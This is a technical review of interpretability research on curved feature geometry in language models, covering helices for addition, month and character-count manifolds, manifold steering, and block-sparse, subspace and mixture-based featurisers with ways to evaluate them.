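| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so the helix's advantage comes from the choice of functions, not their number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect. Splitting the numbers into training and test sets made no meaningful difference. Removing the helix dimensions from the activation hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

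The helix did well on subtraction, but the nine principal components did better on integer division by 5 (5.24 against 4.55), multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). Number representations may therefore have structure beyond the helix that matters for these tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and most later MLPs use it to produce the answer. At some layers, the helix for a + b described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

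The researchers also tested individual neurons. When they fixed all but 4,587 neurons (about 1% of the total) at their average values, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the inputs to those 4,587 neurons with values from a periodic formula in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

How the models add the two angles is still unknown. Doing so requires something like the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication in the MLPs. Small transformers trained on modular addition can also learn a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, so finding circles doesn't show which algorithm a model runs. The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

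### Months as numbers

A model may use the same kind of addition to answer calendar questions. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. They locate the addition in layer 18, where individual neurons fire in very similar patterns for plain sums and calendar questions.

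The module works on several circles in parallel. For 8 + 6, the circle with period 2 gives 0, and the circles with periods 5 and 10 both give 4. These results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, so the circle with period 100 is needed only to distinguish numbers that are ten apart. Such numbers are 36° apart on that circle, compared with 3.6° for neighbouring numbers, so a rough position is enough to identify 14.

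Feucht and colleagues tested the module on the question "What month is sixteen months after August?" When they changed the module's output to a different sum on all the circles at once, the model's answer changed to the corresponding month. They had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". An edit this large can outweigh the rest of the activation. The experiment shows that later layers can turn a number on these circles into a month, but the post gives no figure for how much of the model's normal behaviour depends on the circles.

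If this account is right, the month circle could encode the starting month while the addition takes place on number circles. None of the module's circles has a period of 12. Replacing one month with another on the month circle would then produce the right answer for the new month even if the model never rotated anything around that circle, so the experiments on it would not show that the model adds by rotation there. Engels and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in Goodfire's study, but nobody has shown that the two models solve the task in the same way.

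### Counting characters towards a line break

Many documents keep their lines within a fixed width, so a model predicting such text has to work out when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

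When the researchers averaged the activations after the first layers for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance. A linear probe on the activations still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count doesn't lie along a line. Ten latents of a dictionary similar to an SAE tile the curve, with two or three of them active at a time.

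Gurnee and colleagues first set the curve's subspace to zero, and the model's loss rose sharply on line breaks but hardly changed on other tokens. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They then changed the count in the example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, on the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to switch the model's prediction between a line break and the next word.

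The model also represents the width of earlier lines on a curve. Attention heads that the researchers call *boundary heads* compare the two. An attention head decides how strongly to draw on an earlier token by taking a dot product between two vectors, after multiplying each by a learned matrix. In a simplified version with a single circle, let a count of i characters lie at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k at 2k degrees. If the head's matrices rotate the count forward by 10°, the dot product is

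cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

This is largest when i = k − 5, so the head responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the line width. A one-dimensional code can't produce this peak, because if the count and the width were single numbers, the head would multiply them and the product would keep rising with i.

A single circle would separate neighbouring counts poorly, though. In the simplified version, an off-by-one count still gives cos(2°) = 0.9994, almost the maximum. The extra twists in the real curve separate neighbouring counts more clearly. The model also combines the outputs of several boundary heads with different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of these outputs forms a two-dimensional curve for the number of characters left. Removing or editing that curve also mainly affects line breaks.

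Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations reached an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning it ranked a real line break above another position 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's prediction of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues plot the effects of their edits but don't combine them into a single figure for the share of behaviour explained.

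The researchers also tested the account by changing the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads restart the count at "@@", because "@@" marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the length of the line, interfered with these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. Most of 180 two-character insertions had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code. This test avoids the objection that an edited activation might never occur in practice, because the model processes even an unusual prompt normally.

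The evidence that the model computes with the geometry is stronger here than for the weekdays, because the researchers could see the rotation in the weights of the boundary heads. But they don't claim that the curve is the only correct description. The ten latents and their interactions describe the same calculation in a more complicated way. The study also covers only one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

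### Steering along the curve

The edits described so far move an activation to a chosen point. If the model relies on a curve, the path between two points should also matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared a straight path through activation space with a path along a fitted curve.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer, reduced these to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through the averages in their natural order. Straight-line steering from h₀ to h₁ uses the points (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t between 0 and 1. *Manifold steering* follows the curve between them. For every pair of answers, the researchers tried 50 points on each path with 16 prompts.

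The model's most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight line between those two days, probability jumped from Monday to Thursday, and near the middle it sometimes went to unrelated tokens.

To score this, they drew a second curve through the model's normal output distributions. For each steered output p, they found the nearest distribution q on that curve and calculated the distance

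−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance between two distributions is zero if they are identical. A path's energy is the distance accumulated along it, and a low energy means the outputs resemble ones the model normally gives.

They also ran the test in reverse, which they call a *pullback*. They chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring these to follow the activation curve. They then used R² to measure how closely the activations they found follow that curve, with the straight line as the baseline.

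| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, line | R², pullback | R², line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve lowers the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the absolute values for letters and ages are puzzling. If the energy is an average over the path, as the paper's formula implies, an energy of 0.34 corresponds to an overlap of about 71% with a normal output, and 5.21 to about 0.5%. That doesn't fit the smooth transitions in the paper's plots, so the scores for different tasks may not be on the same scale.

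Distances along the activation curve also correlated with distances along the output curve, from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, from 0.36 to 0.89. Wurgaft and colleagues find the match along the curves striking because the two geometries could have differed.

The high correlations are partly built into the method. Suppose the 26 letters were represented by 26 perpendicular vectors of equal length and formed no meaningful curve. Any two letters would be the same distance apart, so the length of a path through them in alphabetical order would be proportional to the number of steps. If the outputs were also evenly spaced, the correlation would be almost perfect, but it would reflect the order that the researchers imposed on both curves.

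Much the same is true of the smooth transitions. The fitted curve passes through or very near the average activation for Tuesday, so a path along it should produce "Tuesday" there, however the model arranges the days. The pullback is better evidence, because the search could have found activations far from the curve, although limiting it to the 32 leading components of the normal activations made results near the curve somewhat more likely. In the case of ages, more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

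Another experiment makes it less likely that the shape comes only from word statistics in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with words from a random walk on the grid. The model's activations formed a two-dimensional sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions along a row with little effect on the column, while steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump. The training data can't have contained this grid, though the prompt shows which words are neighbours.

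All of these experiments alter the model's output directly. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the model may have already computed the answer by then, leaving later layers only to read it out. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate variables in the middle of a calculation, which would be the more interesting test.

### Steering a belief about a distribution

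*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a quantity that the prompt never states. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so the model had in effect estimated the distribution's mean and standard deviation. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations followed a curve.

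The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. The usual steering method, which adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, produced outputs with a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. This can happen if the output is an equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700, which has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations kept the outputs much closer to the intended distribution.

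Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes. Moving along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Combining the directions of several probes according to the desired mean kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. The paper plots the steering results but gives no summary score, so it's hard to say how large the improvement is.

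This experiment is evidence against a simple one-dimensional code for the mean. If the activations for 300, 500 and 700 were evenly spaced on a straight line, the midpoint between those for 300 and 700 would be the normal activation for 500. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model needs the curve, because the curve came from average activations that included those for 500. Moving along it to 500 therefore mostly restores a state that the model produces anyway.

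### Does the curvature matter?

Evidence for curved geometry in neural networks, which Goodfire calls "abundant and undeniable", does not by itself show that models compute with that geometry. Successful patching shows only that a subspace carries enough information to change the answer. Engels and colleagues leave open whether models use these representations in ways that require them to be nonlinear. For example, later layers might treat the days of the week as seven separate items that happen to lie on a circle.

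The failure of straight-line steering doesn't rule this out. Take the point halfway between Monday and Thursday, and suppose later layers compare it with each day by a dot product. The result depends on the arrangement of the days:

| Arrangement of the days | Score for Monday and Thursday | Score for Tuesday and Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Seven perpendicular directions | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neighbours have similarity 0.5, others 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
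| A flat circle | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With perpendicular directions, the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. It does the same in the second arrangement, the table of similarities from the previous section. On a flat circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, but its angle still moves past Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answer in the middle would be one of those days. The jumps are therefore evidence against a flat circle with a readout based on angle, and they are what seven separate features would produce. Engels and colleagues edited a circle on another token, in earlier layers and in other models, so the two results need not conflict.

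Better controls would compare the fitted shape with alternatives that contain the same information:

| Control | If the shape matters | If the model looks up separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the circle without Tuesday, then edit an activation to where Tuesday should be | The model answers as it would for Tuesday | The model gives the answer for a neighbouring day or none |
| Fit the circle to the days in a scrambled order | The edit works much less well | The edit works about as well |
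| Steer through the same values in a scrambled order | Outputs between the values become less natural | Outputs between the values are no worse than before |
| Join neighbouring values with straight segments | The smooth curve gives more natural outputs between the values | The smooth curve has no advantage |

The last control is the only one that tests curvature separately from order. The straight segments pass through the same values in the same order as the curve, so any difference in effect must come from the points between those values. Researchers should also keep the edits at their natural size and compare them with edits in random subspaces of the same dimension.

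Removing a subspace tests only whether the model needs the information stored there. The addition helix and the character-count curve both pass this test. But a model that relied on a lookup table would also fail without it, so passing doesn't show whether the model computes with the shape.

Of the cases here, the addition helix comes closest to passing the control with missing values. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted its formula to some of the numbers, it still worked on the rest. If the model looked up each number separately, we wouldn't expect the held-out numbers to fall where the formula predicts. Their scrambled helix is harder to interpret. Nine functions can't fit 100 numbers in an arbitrary order, so the scrambled version probably failed because it didn't reproduce the activations at all. A scrambled circle could fit seven days quite well, which would make the control more informative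 for weekdays.

The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku provide a different kind of evidence because they use the same learned matrices to shift every count by a similar amount relative to the line width, whereas a lookup table could hold unrelated entries for each combination of count and width. The heads need at least two dimensions to make this comparison by rotation, and the additional curvature lets the model tell nearby counts apart without giving each one its own dimension.

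## Building featurisers whose unit is a subspace or a region

Every featuriser assumes something about how a model composes its activations. An ordinary SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions with non-negative strengths, and it describes every activation that way whether or not the assumption holds. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues argue that SAEs fail to recover concepts whose geometry violates their assumptions, for instance when concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy. They doubt that any single SAE design can suit every case.

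A researcher who suspects that features occupy planes or curves can also start by specifying how activations might arise, then derive the featuriser from that description.

### Deriving block sparsity

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this for the additive mixture of manifolds. They also assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of r dimensions that passes through zero. An activation then arises in three steps:

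1. Switch each feature on with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. For each feature that is on, pick a point in its subspace, with all points up to some maximum distance from zero equally likely.
3. Add up the chosen points and a little Gaussian noise.

The featuriser has to run these steps backwards. Let D_g be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular directions spanning the subspace of feature g, and let z_g be the r coordinates of the chosen point. Given the activation x, the most probable coordinates are those that minimise

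½‖x − (D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …)‖² + λ × (number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0)

The squared-error term comes from the noise. Each active block adds a penalty of λ, and the values of its coordinates don't change that penalty, because step 2 makes all points equally likely. The result is *block sparsity*, where few blocks are active but the values inside an active block can vary freely. An ordinary SAE penalises every coordinate, so its training favours many narrow latents over a few shared axes.

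The penalty must also stay the same when a block's axes are rotated. Rotating the columns of D_g and the coordinates z_g together leaves the contribution D_g z_g unchanged, so the penalty can depend only on the length ‖z_g‖. The unit of description is therefore the subspace, and the individual columns of D_g need not have a meaning.

The derivation gives the penalty as λ = σ² log((1 − q)V/q), where σ² is the noise variance and V is the volume of the ball of allowed points. With q = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and a disc of radius 1, V is 3.14 and λ is 0.057. Switching a block on then lowers the total loss if it removes an error of length 0.34 or more. But the formula isn't a reliable way to set λ, because the result depends on the unit of length. Measuring the same lengths in a unit 100 times larger makes V tiny and λ negative, which would reward switching every block on. This happens because the formula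 compares the probability of being exactly zero with a probability per unit of volume. In practice, researchers choose λ or the number of active blocks directly.

### Three ways to choose the blocks

Finding the best set of blocks is computationally intractable, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations that each take one pass through an encoder. All three decode by the same sum, x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …, but compute z differently. Below, p = Ex + e is the output of a linear encoder, p_g is block g's part of p, and top_k keeps the k longest blocks and sets the others to zero.

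- Vanilla: z = top_k(Ex + e)
- Grassmannian: z = top_k(γDᵀx), with perpendicular unit columns in every D_g
- Group Lasso: z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖p_g‖, 0) · p_g

The vanilla version is a TopK SAE that ranks blocks instead of latents. It learns its encoder and decoder separately, so training has to limit the size of each D_g. Without a limit, a block's coordinates could grow while its directions shrink, which could place it among the top k without it explaining more.

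The Grassmannian version (a Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension) has no separate encoder. It computes a block's coefficients by projecting the activation onto the block's directions, then multiplies all the results by one learned number γ. Training makes the columns perpendicular again every 20 steps, which is frequent enough because they drift slowly.

The Group Lasso version has no fixed k. It shortens every block by a learned threshold θ_g and sets to zero any block shorter than its threshold. Its loss also includes a penalty on the sum of the block lengths, λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …), which is a block version of the L1 penalty.

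Suppose the encoder gives a two-dimensional block the coordinates (3, −4), which have length 5. With a threshold of 2, the block soft-threshold multiplies both by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

| Operation | Result | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or top_k if the block survives | (3, −4) | 5 | −53° |
| Block soft-threshold, θ = 2 | (1.8, −2.4) | 3 | −53° |
| Subtract 2 from the size of each coordinate | (1, −2) | 2.2 | −63° |
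| ReLU | (3, 0) | 3 | 0° |

If the angle encodes a weekday, only the top two rows preserve it. ReLU would confine every block to non-negative coordinates, which cover only a quarter of a plane or an eighth of a three-dimensional space, so the block-sparse designs use signed coordinates. The Group Lasso preserves the angle but still causes shrinkage. It subtracts the same amount from every block's length, so lengths of 5 and 3 become 3 and 1.

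In each block, the length ‖z_g‖ shows where the feature is present, as a latent's strength does, and the coordinates show which value the feature has. The learned axes are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues collect a block's contributions D_g z_g over many inputs and use PCA to find axes for them.

All three versions also need an extra loss term to prevent blocks that never fire. This term trains the longest unselected blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks left over.

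### Letting each block find its own dimension

Block-sparse featurisers give every feature the same number of dimensions, r, though a yes/no feature needs one and a weekday needs at least two. Dalili and Mahdavi propose *subspace-aware sparse autoencoders* (SASA), which select blocks as the vanilla design does but add a penalty to discourage each block from using unnecessary dimensions.

The penalty applies to the matrix W_g = D_gE_g, which maps an activation to the block's contribution. It is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which W_g stretches vectors along its main directions. Take one direction, and let v be the feature's average squared size along it. Passing a fraction w of that direction through the block costs

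v(1 − w)² + λw

This is smallest at w = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if v is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the block keeps 90% of a direction with v = 0.5 and drops one with v = 0.04, so its rank adapts to the feature.

The same penalty raises the loss when a feature is split between blocks. Take a feature that is a unit circle, with v = 0.5 in both directions. If one block represents the whole circle, the loss is 0.19. If two blocks share it, each taking a pair of opposite quarters, the loss is at least 0.33, because each quarter still varies in both directions and both blocks are penalised for two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this holds for any single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. If the blocks are wide enough, only one may fire per input and λ is small enough, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

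The penalty can delete rare features, because v is averaged over all inputs while the penalty doesn't depend on how often a block fires. A feature with a mean square of 0.5 when active, but active on only 1% of inputs, has v = 0.005, and λ = 0.1 would delete it. Keeping it requires λ below 0.01, but then the penalty would no longer remove the small direction with v = 0.04 from a common feature. In practice, blocks also adapt only partly to the dimension of their features. On artificial activations with known subspaces, the penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

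The theorem covers one feature at a time. For sums of features, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a classical guarantee that a greedy search finds the s active blocks of a known dictionary if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest overlap between any two blocks. Their GPT-2 set-up has 20 active blocks, so μ would have to be below 0.026. But the dictionary has 4,096 blocks of six directions each, and any set of 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with a dot product of at least 0.036. The guarantee therefore can't apply at this scale, though selection may still work most of the time because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

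They also argue that subspaces need less training data, because a fragmented dictionary requires examples for every fragment. Their bounds don't establish this for small features. For a circle in 768 dimensions, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, covering all 16 lines takes at least 86 samples, while the guarantee for estimating the plane requires about 530,000. The claim is still plausible because the second bound is very loose: two noiseless samples in different directions are enough to determine a plane.

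### Regions instead of sums

A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA) starts from a different guess, that each activation comes from one region of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, base it on evidence that activations form clusters of related meaning, with only a few directions of variation inside each cluster. To produce an activation, the model picks a region c and computes

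x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

Here μ_c is the region's centre, the columns of W_c are its main directions of variation, and z is a short list of normally distributed coordinates. The noise is independent in each coordinate of the activation. An ordinary clustering algorithm supplies the starting centres, and training then adjusts the centres and directions to maximise the probability of the observed activations. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations per mixture.

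Bayes' rule then gives the probability R_c(x) that region c produced a new activation x. These probabilities, called *responsibilities*, sum to one. The reconstruction is a weighted average over regions,

x̂ = R₁(μ₁ + W₁ẑ₁) + R₂(μ₂ + W₂ẑ₂) + …

where ẑ_c is the best estimate of the coordinates if region c is the right one. The estimate is cautious. If a region has the single direction (2, 0), the noise has variance 1 and x lies at (3, 1) from the centre, then ẑ is 1.2 and the reconstructed offset is (2.4, 0). The method attributes the rest to noise.

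An MFA region has its own centre, whereas a block-sparse subspace always passes through zero. The region therefore suits a cluster that is far from zero and varies in only a few directions. Shafran and colleagues also steer towards the centre μ_c, replacing the activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ_c instead of adding a vector. If x is a sum of several features, this edit also removes a fraction α of every other feature in the sum.

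As with blocks, the data determine the subspace but not the individual columns of W_c. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts, therefore treats a whole region as the unit. It picks the region whose average responsibility is highest on text containing the concept relative to text without it, and represents the concept by that region's shifted subspace.

### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

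Suppose one feature contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 3). When both are present, the activation is (3, 3). A mixture with one region per feature can only return a weighted average of the two contributions, with weights that add to one, so its output lies on the line between them. The closest it can get is (1.5, 1.5), half the true activation. As Fel and colleagues explain, responsibilities of 0.5 each mean that the two features are equally likely to have produced the activation, so they can't represent both features contributing to it.

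A mixture could avoid the error by using a separate region for each combination of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 128 features and four active at a time, there are 10.7 million. Such a mixture would also hide structure, as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes.

This may not matter if only a few thousand combinations ever occur in text, because 32,000 regions could cover them well and each region would describe a realistic state of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose another alternative to SAEs and prove that its best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread across a union of manifolds. In a union, each point belongs to one manifold or another, so the proof doesn't extend to activations in which several manifolds contribute at once.

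### Rectified groups, quadratic latents and greedy selection

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, also uses groups of coordinates. According to Fel and colleagues, its encoder passes the activation through a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. The leaky ReLU treats opposite directions unequally, although the additive model gives positive values no special role. The encoder then splits the result into groups called experts, compresses each to a few coordinates and keeps the groups with the largest norms across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active groups than others.

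In the bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, each latent is a quadratic function of the activation, built from products of two weighted sums. Let a and b be the coordinates of a point in a plane, at distance ρ from the centre and angle φ. Since a² + b² = ρ², a single quadratic latent can respond equally to every point on a circle around the centre. Two other quadratic latents, a² − b² = ρ² cos 2φ and 2ab = ρ² sin 2φ, vary with position on the circle, but they take the same values at opposite points, so they can't distinguish φ from φ + 180°. Squaring also mixes features that contribute to the same coordinate. If two features contribute 1 and 2, the square is 9, not 1 + 4. Quadratic latents are therefore easiest to interpret when features hardly overlap.

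Matching-pursuit SAEs, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep single directions but choose them one at a time, each time fitting what remains of the activation. For the activation (3, 0.2, 1) in the first section's worked example, matching pursuit picks latent 1 and subtracts its contribution, which removes most of the interference in latent 4. It then picks latent 3, leaving a squared error of 0.04. An encoder that took the two largest dot products at the start would pick latents 1 and 4, leaving an error of 4.25.

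Matching pursuit helps when the true directions overlap, for example because one concept is a special case of another. It takes one step for every active latent, and an early mistake stays in the result. A single direction still can't represent a circle, so matching pursuit doesn't remove the reason for tiling. The greedy approach also works with blocks, where each step chooses the subspace that explains the most of the remainder.

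### A comparison on artificial manifolds

Fel and colleagues compared several of these featurisers on data with known features. They placed 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest took the other seven shapes from the benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues. Each activation was a noiseless sum of random points from four of the features. The features' subspaces had about 237 dimensions in total, so the features were in superposition, which they probably were not in that benchmark.

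For each feature, they found the block whose firing best predicted when the feature was present, and measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution that block alone reproduced. For the SAE, they used as many latents as the feature has ambient dimensions. A method told which features are active and which subspaces they occupy scores 0.99.

| Featuriser | Score | Score after repair | Repair |
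|---|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 | Signed coordinates, top-k selection for each input |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 | Add the best-fitting subspaces instead of averaging |

The MFA score is about what the argument on sums predicts. If the mixture divided its weight evenly among the four active features, it would return a quarter of each contribution and reproduce 1 − (3/4)² = 44% of the variance. Trained responsibilities are rarely so even, so the agreement may be partly luck. The repaired version discards the responsibilities, picks a few subspaces and fits all their coordinates together. Its score of 0.88 shows that the mixture's subspaces were useful and that the original error came mainly from how they were combined. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons the assumption they trained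 the mixture under.

The SAE's score reflects how widely the information is spread more than how much of it is lost. Still, half of the features are line segments, which an SAE is designed for, so an average of 0.53 means the SAE either did very poorly on the curved features or also had trouble with the straight ones.

The comparison mostly tests whether a featuriser works when its assumptions hold. The data are sums of points in flat subspaces, with exactly four features active in each sum. The vanilla design did best with k = 4, the true number, and the repair of SMixAE adds the same kind of selection. Data drawn from separate Gaussian regions would presumably favour MFA, because they would match its assumptions. Fel and colleagues say their designs suit one kind of geometry, and suspect that block sparsity would suit language or video poorly, since structure there may be hierarchical or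 extend over time.

### Choosing the block size, the sign and the encoder

A good starting point for choosing the block size is the ambient dimension of the features the researcher expects to find. That dimension is three for the weekdays in GPT-2, counting intensity, and about six for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reconstruction quality can't determine the block size, because it improves whenever blocks get larger.

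Blocks that are too small tile a feature as single latents do, though less severely. For a sphere of radius 1, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of any given plane through the centre. A block-sparse featuriser that can use only one block at a time therefore needs at least ten blocks of size two to reconstruct every point on the sphere to within 0.1, whereas one block of size three is enough.

Blocks that are too large can merge features. One six-dimensional SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Block sparsity alone can't establish whether these belong together, but the separability and mixture indices can help. Unused dimensions are less harmful, but how many there are also depends on the design. On the vision model DINOv3, 16-dimensional Group Lasso blocks made effective use of about 17% of their dimensions, compared with 60 to 66% for the other two designs. It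 is therefore safer to train several block sizes within one design and check how many dimensions the blocks fill than to rely on one run.

Signed coordinates are the right choice for circles and for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as those that produce pairs of opposite dense latents. They can mislead when a network stores two unrelated features in opposite directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. A signed block of size one would treat both as a single feature, and its length would not show which one was active, so a label based on the length would describe a mixture. Looking separately at the texts where the coordinate is most positive and most negative would reveal the mixture.

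Tying the encoder to the decoder forces a block to detect and write a feature in the same subspace, which makes the block easier to interpret. But a tied encoder can't correct for overlap between blocks. Suppose two blocks of size one have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both features are present with strength 1. The activation is (1.6, 0.8), and its dot product with each direction is 1.6. Setting γ to 0.625 would correct this, but when only one feature is present, its strength would come out as 0.625 instead of 1. A free encoder with the weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) gets all these cases right. With far more blocks than dimensions, no linear encoder can remove every overlap, so training fits a free encoder to the combinations that are most common in its training data, and it may do worse on unusual text.

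Selecting blocks by length can also make the featuriser miss a feature whose value is close to zero, whichever encoder is used. If a feature's values fill a disc, those near the centre produce a short block, which may lose its place to interference from other features. Lowering the threshold recovers these values but lets in more false detections. An extra dimension that is always large when the feature is present would distinguish a near-zero value from an absent feature, but the featuriser can use one only if the model provides it.

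## Judging whether a richer featuriser is better

Larger blocks almost always reconstruct activations better, so good reconstruction can't show that blocks are the right unit. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurisers on the final layer of DINOv3, and the variance explained rose with the number of blocks, the number active at once and the size of each block. A single block with as many dimensions as the activation would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

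A featuriser can also reconstruct perfectly without finding any of the true features, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose the true features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE with two latents could use encoder weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and decoder directions (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). When only the first feature is present, the latents have strengths 2 and 1, and the decoder returns the original input, 2 × (2/3, −1/3) + 1 × (−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0). Yet both latents fire on both features, and neither decoder direction matches a true feature's direction. A strict enough sparsity rule would exclude this solution, but Tang and colleagues find that many others remain when there are more latents than features.

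Reconstruction is still useful as a minimum requirement. To set that minimum, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and fed them to linear probes trained on the originals. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) hardly dropped until the variance explained fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These thresholds are only approximate for a featuriser, because rounding spreads its error over all coordinates, whereas a featuriser that explains 80% of the variance might leave out one feature entirely, which would matter a great deal for a task that depends on it.

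### Counting the bits

Among featurisers that meet the minimum, Fel and colleagues prefer the one that gives the shortest description of the activations. Imagine sending an activation to someone who will rebuild it to within a fixed error. The *description length* is the number of bits this takes, and it has four parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Which k of the G blocks are active | log₂ of the number of ways to choose k from G |
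| Code | The coordinates inside the active blocks | ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) for a coordinate with variance v |
| Residual | What the blocks fail to reconstruct | The same formula, for each direction of the residual |
| Dictionary | The directions themselves, shared by N activations | ½ · G · b(d − b) · log₂(N)/N |

Here δ is the error allowed in each direction, b is the block size and d is the dimension of the activations. Larger blocks shrink the residual but need more coordinates, so the total can be smallest at a moderate block size.

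Grouping directions into blocks most directly reduces the bits needed to specify the support, meaning which directions are active. With 1,000 blocks of four directions and eight blocks active, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible choices, so identifying the active blocks takes about 64 bits. An SAE that has the same 4,000 directions as separate latents, with 32 active, needs about 265 bits. Both methods also encode 32 coordinates, and with 100 million activations of 768 dimensions, the dictionary adds only about 0.4 bits per activation to each. The blocks need 201 fewer bits because identifying one block specifies four directions at once.

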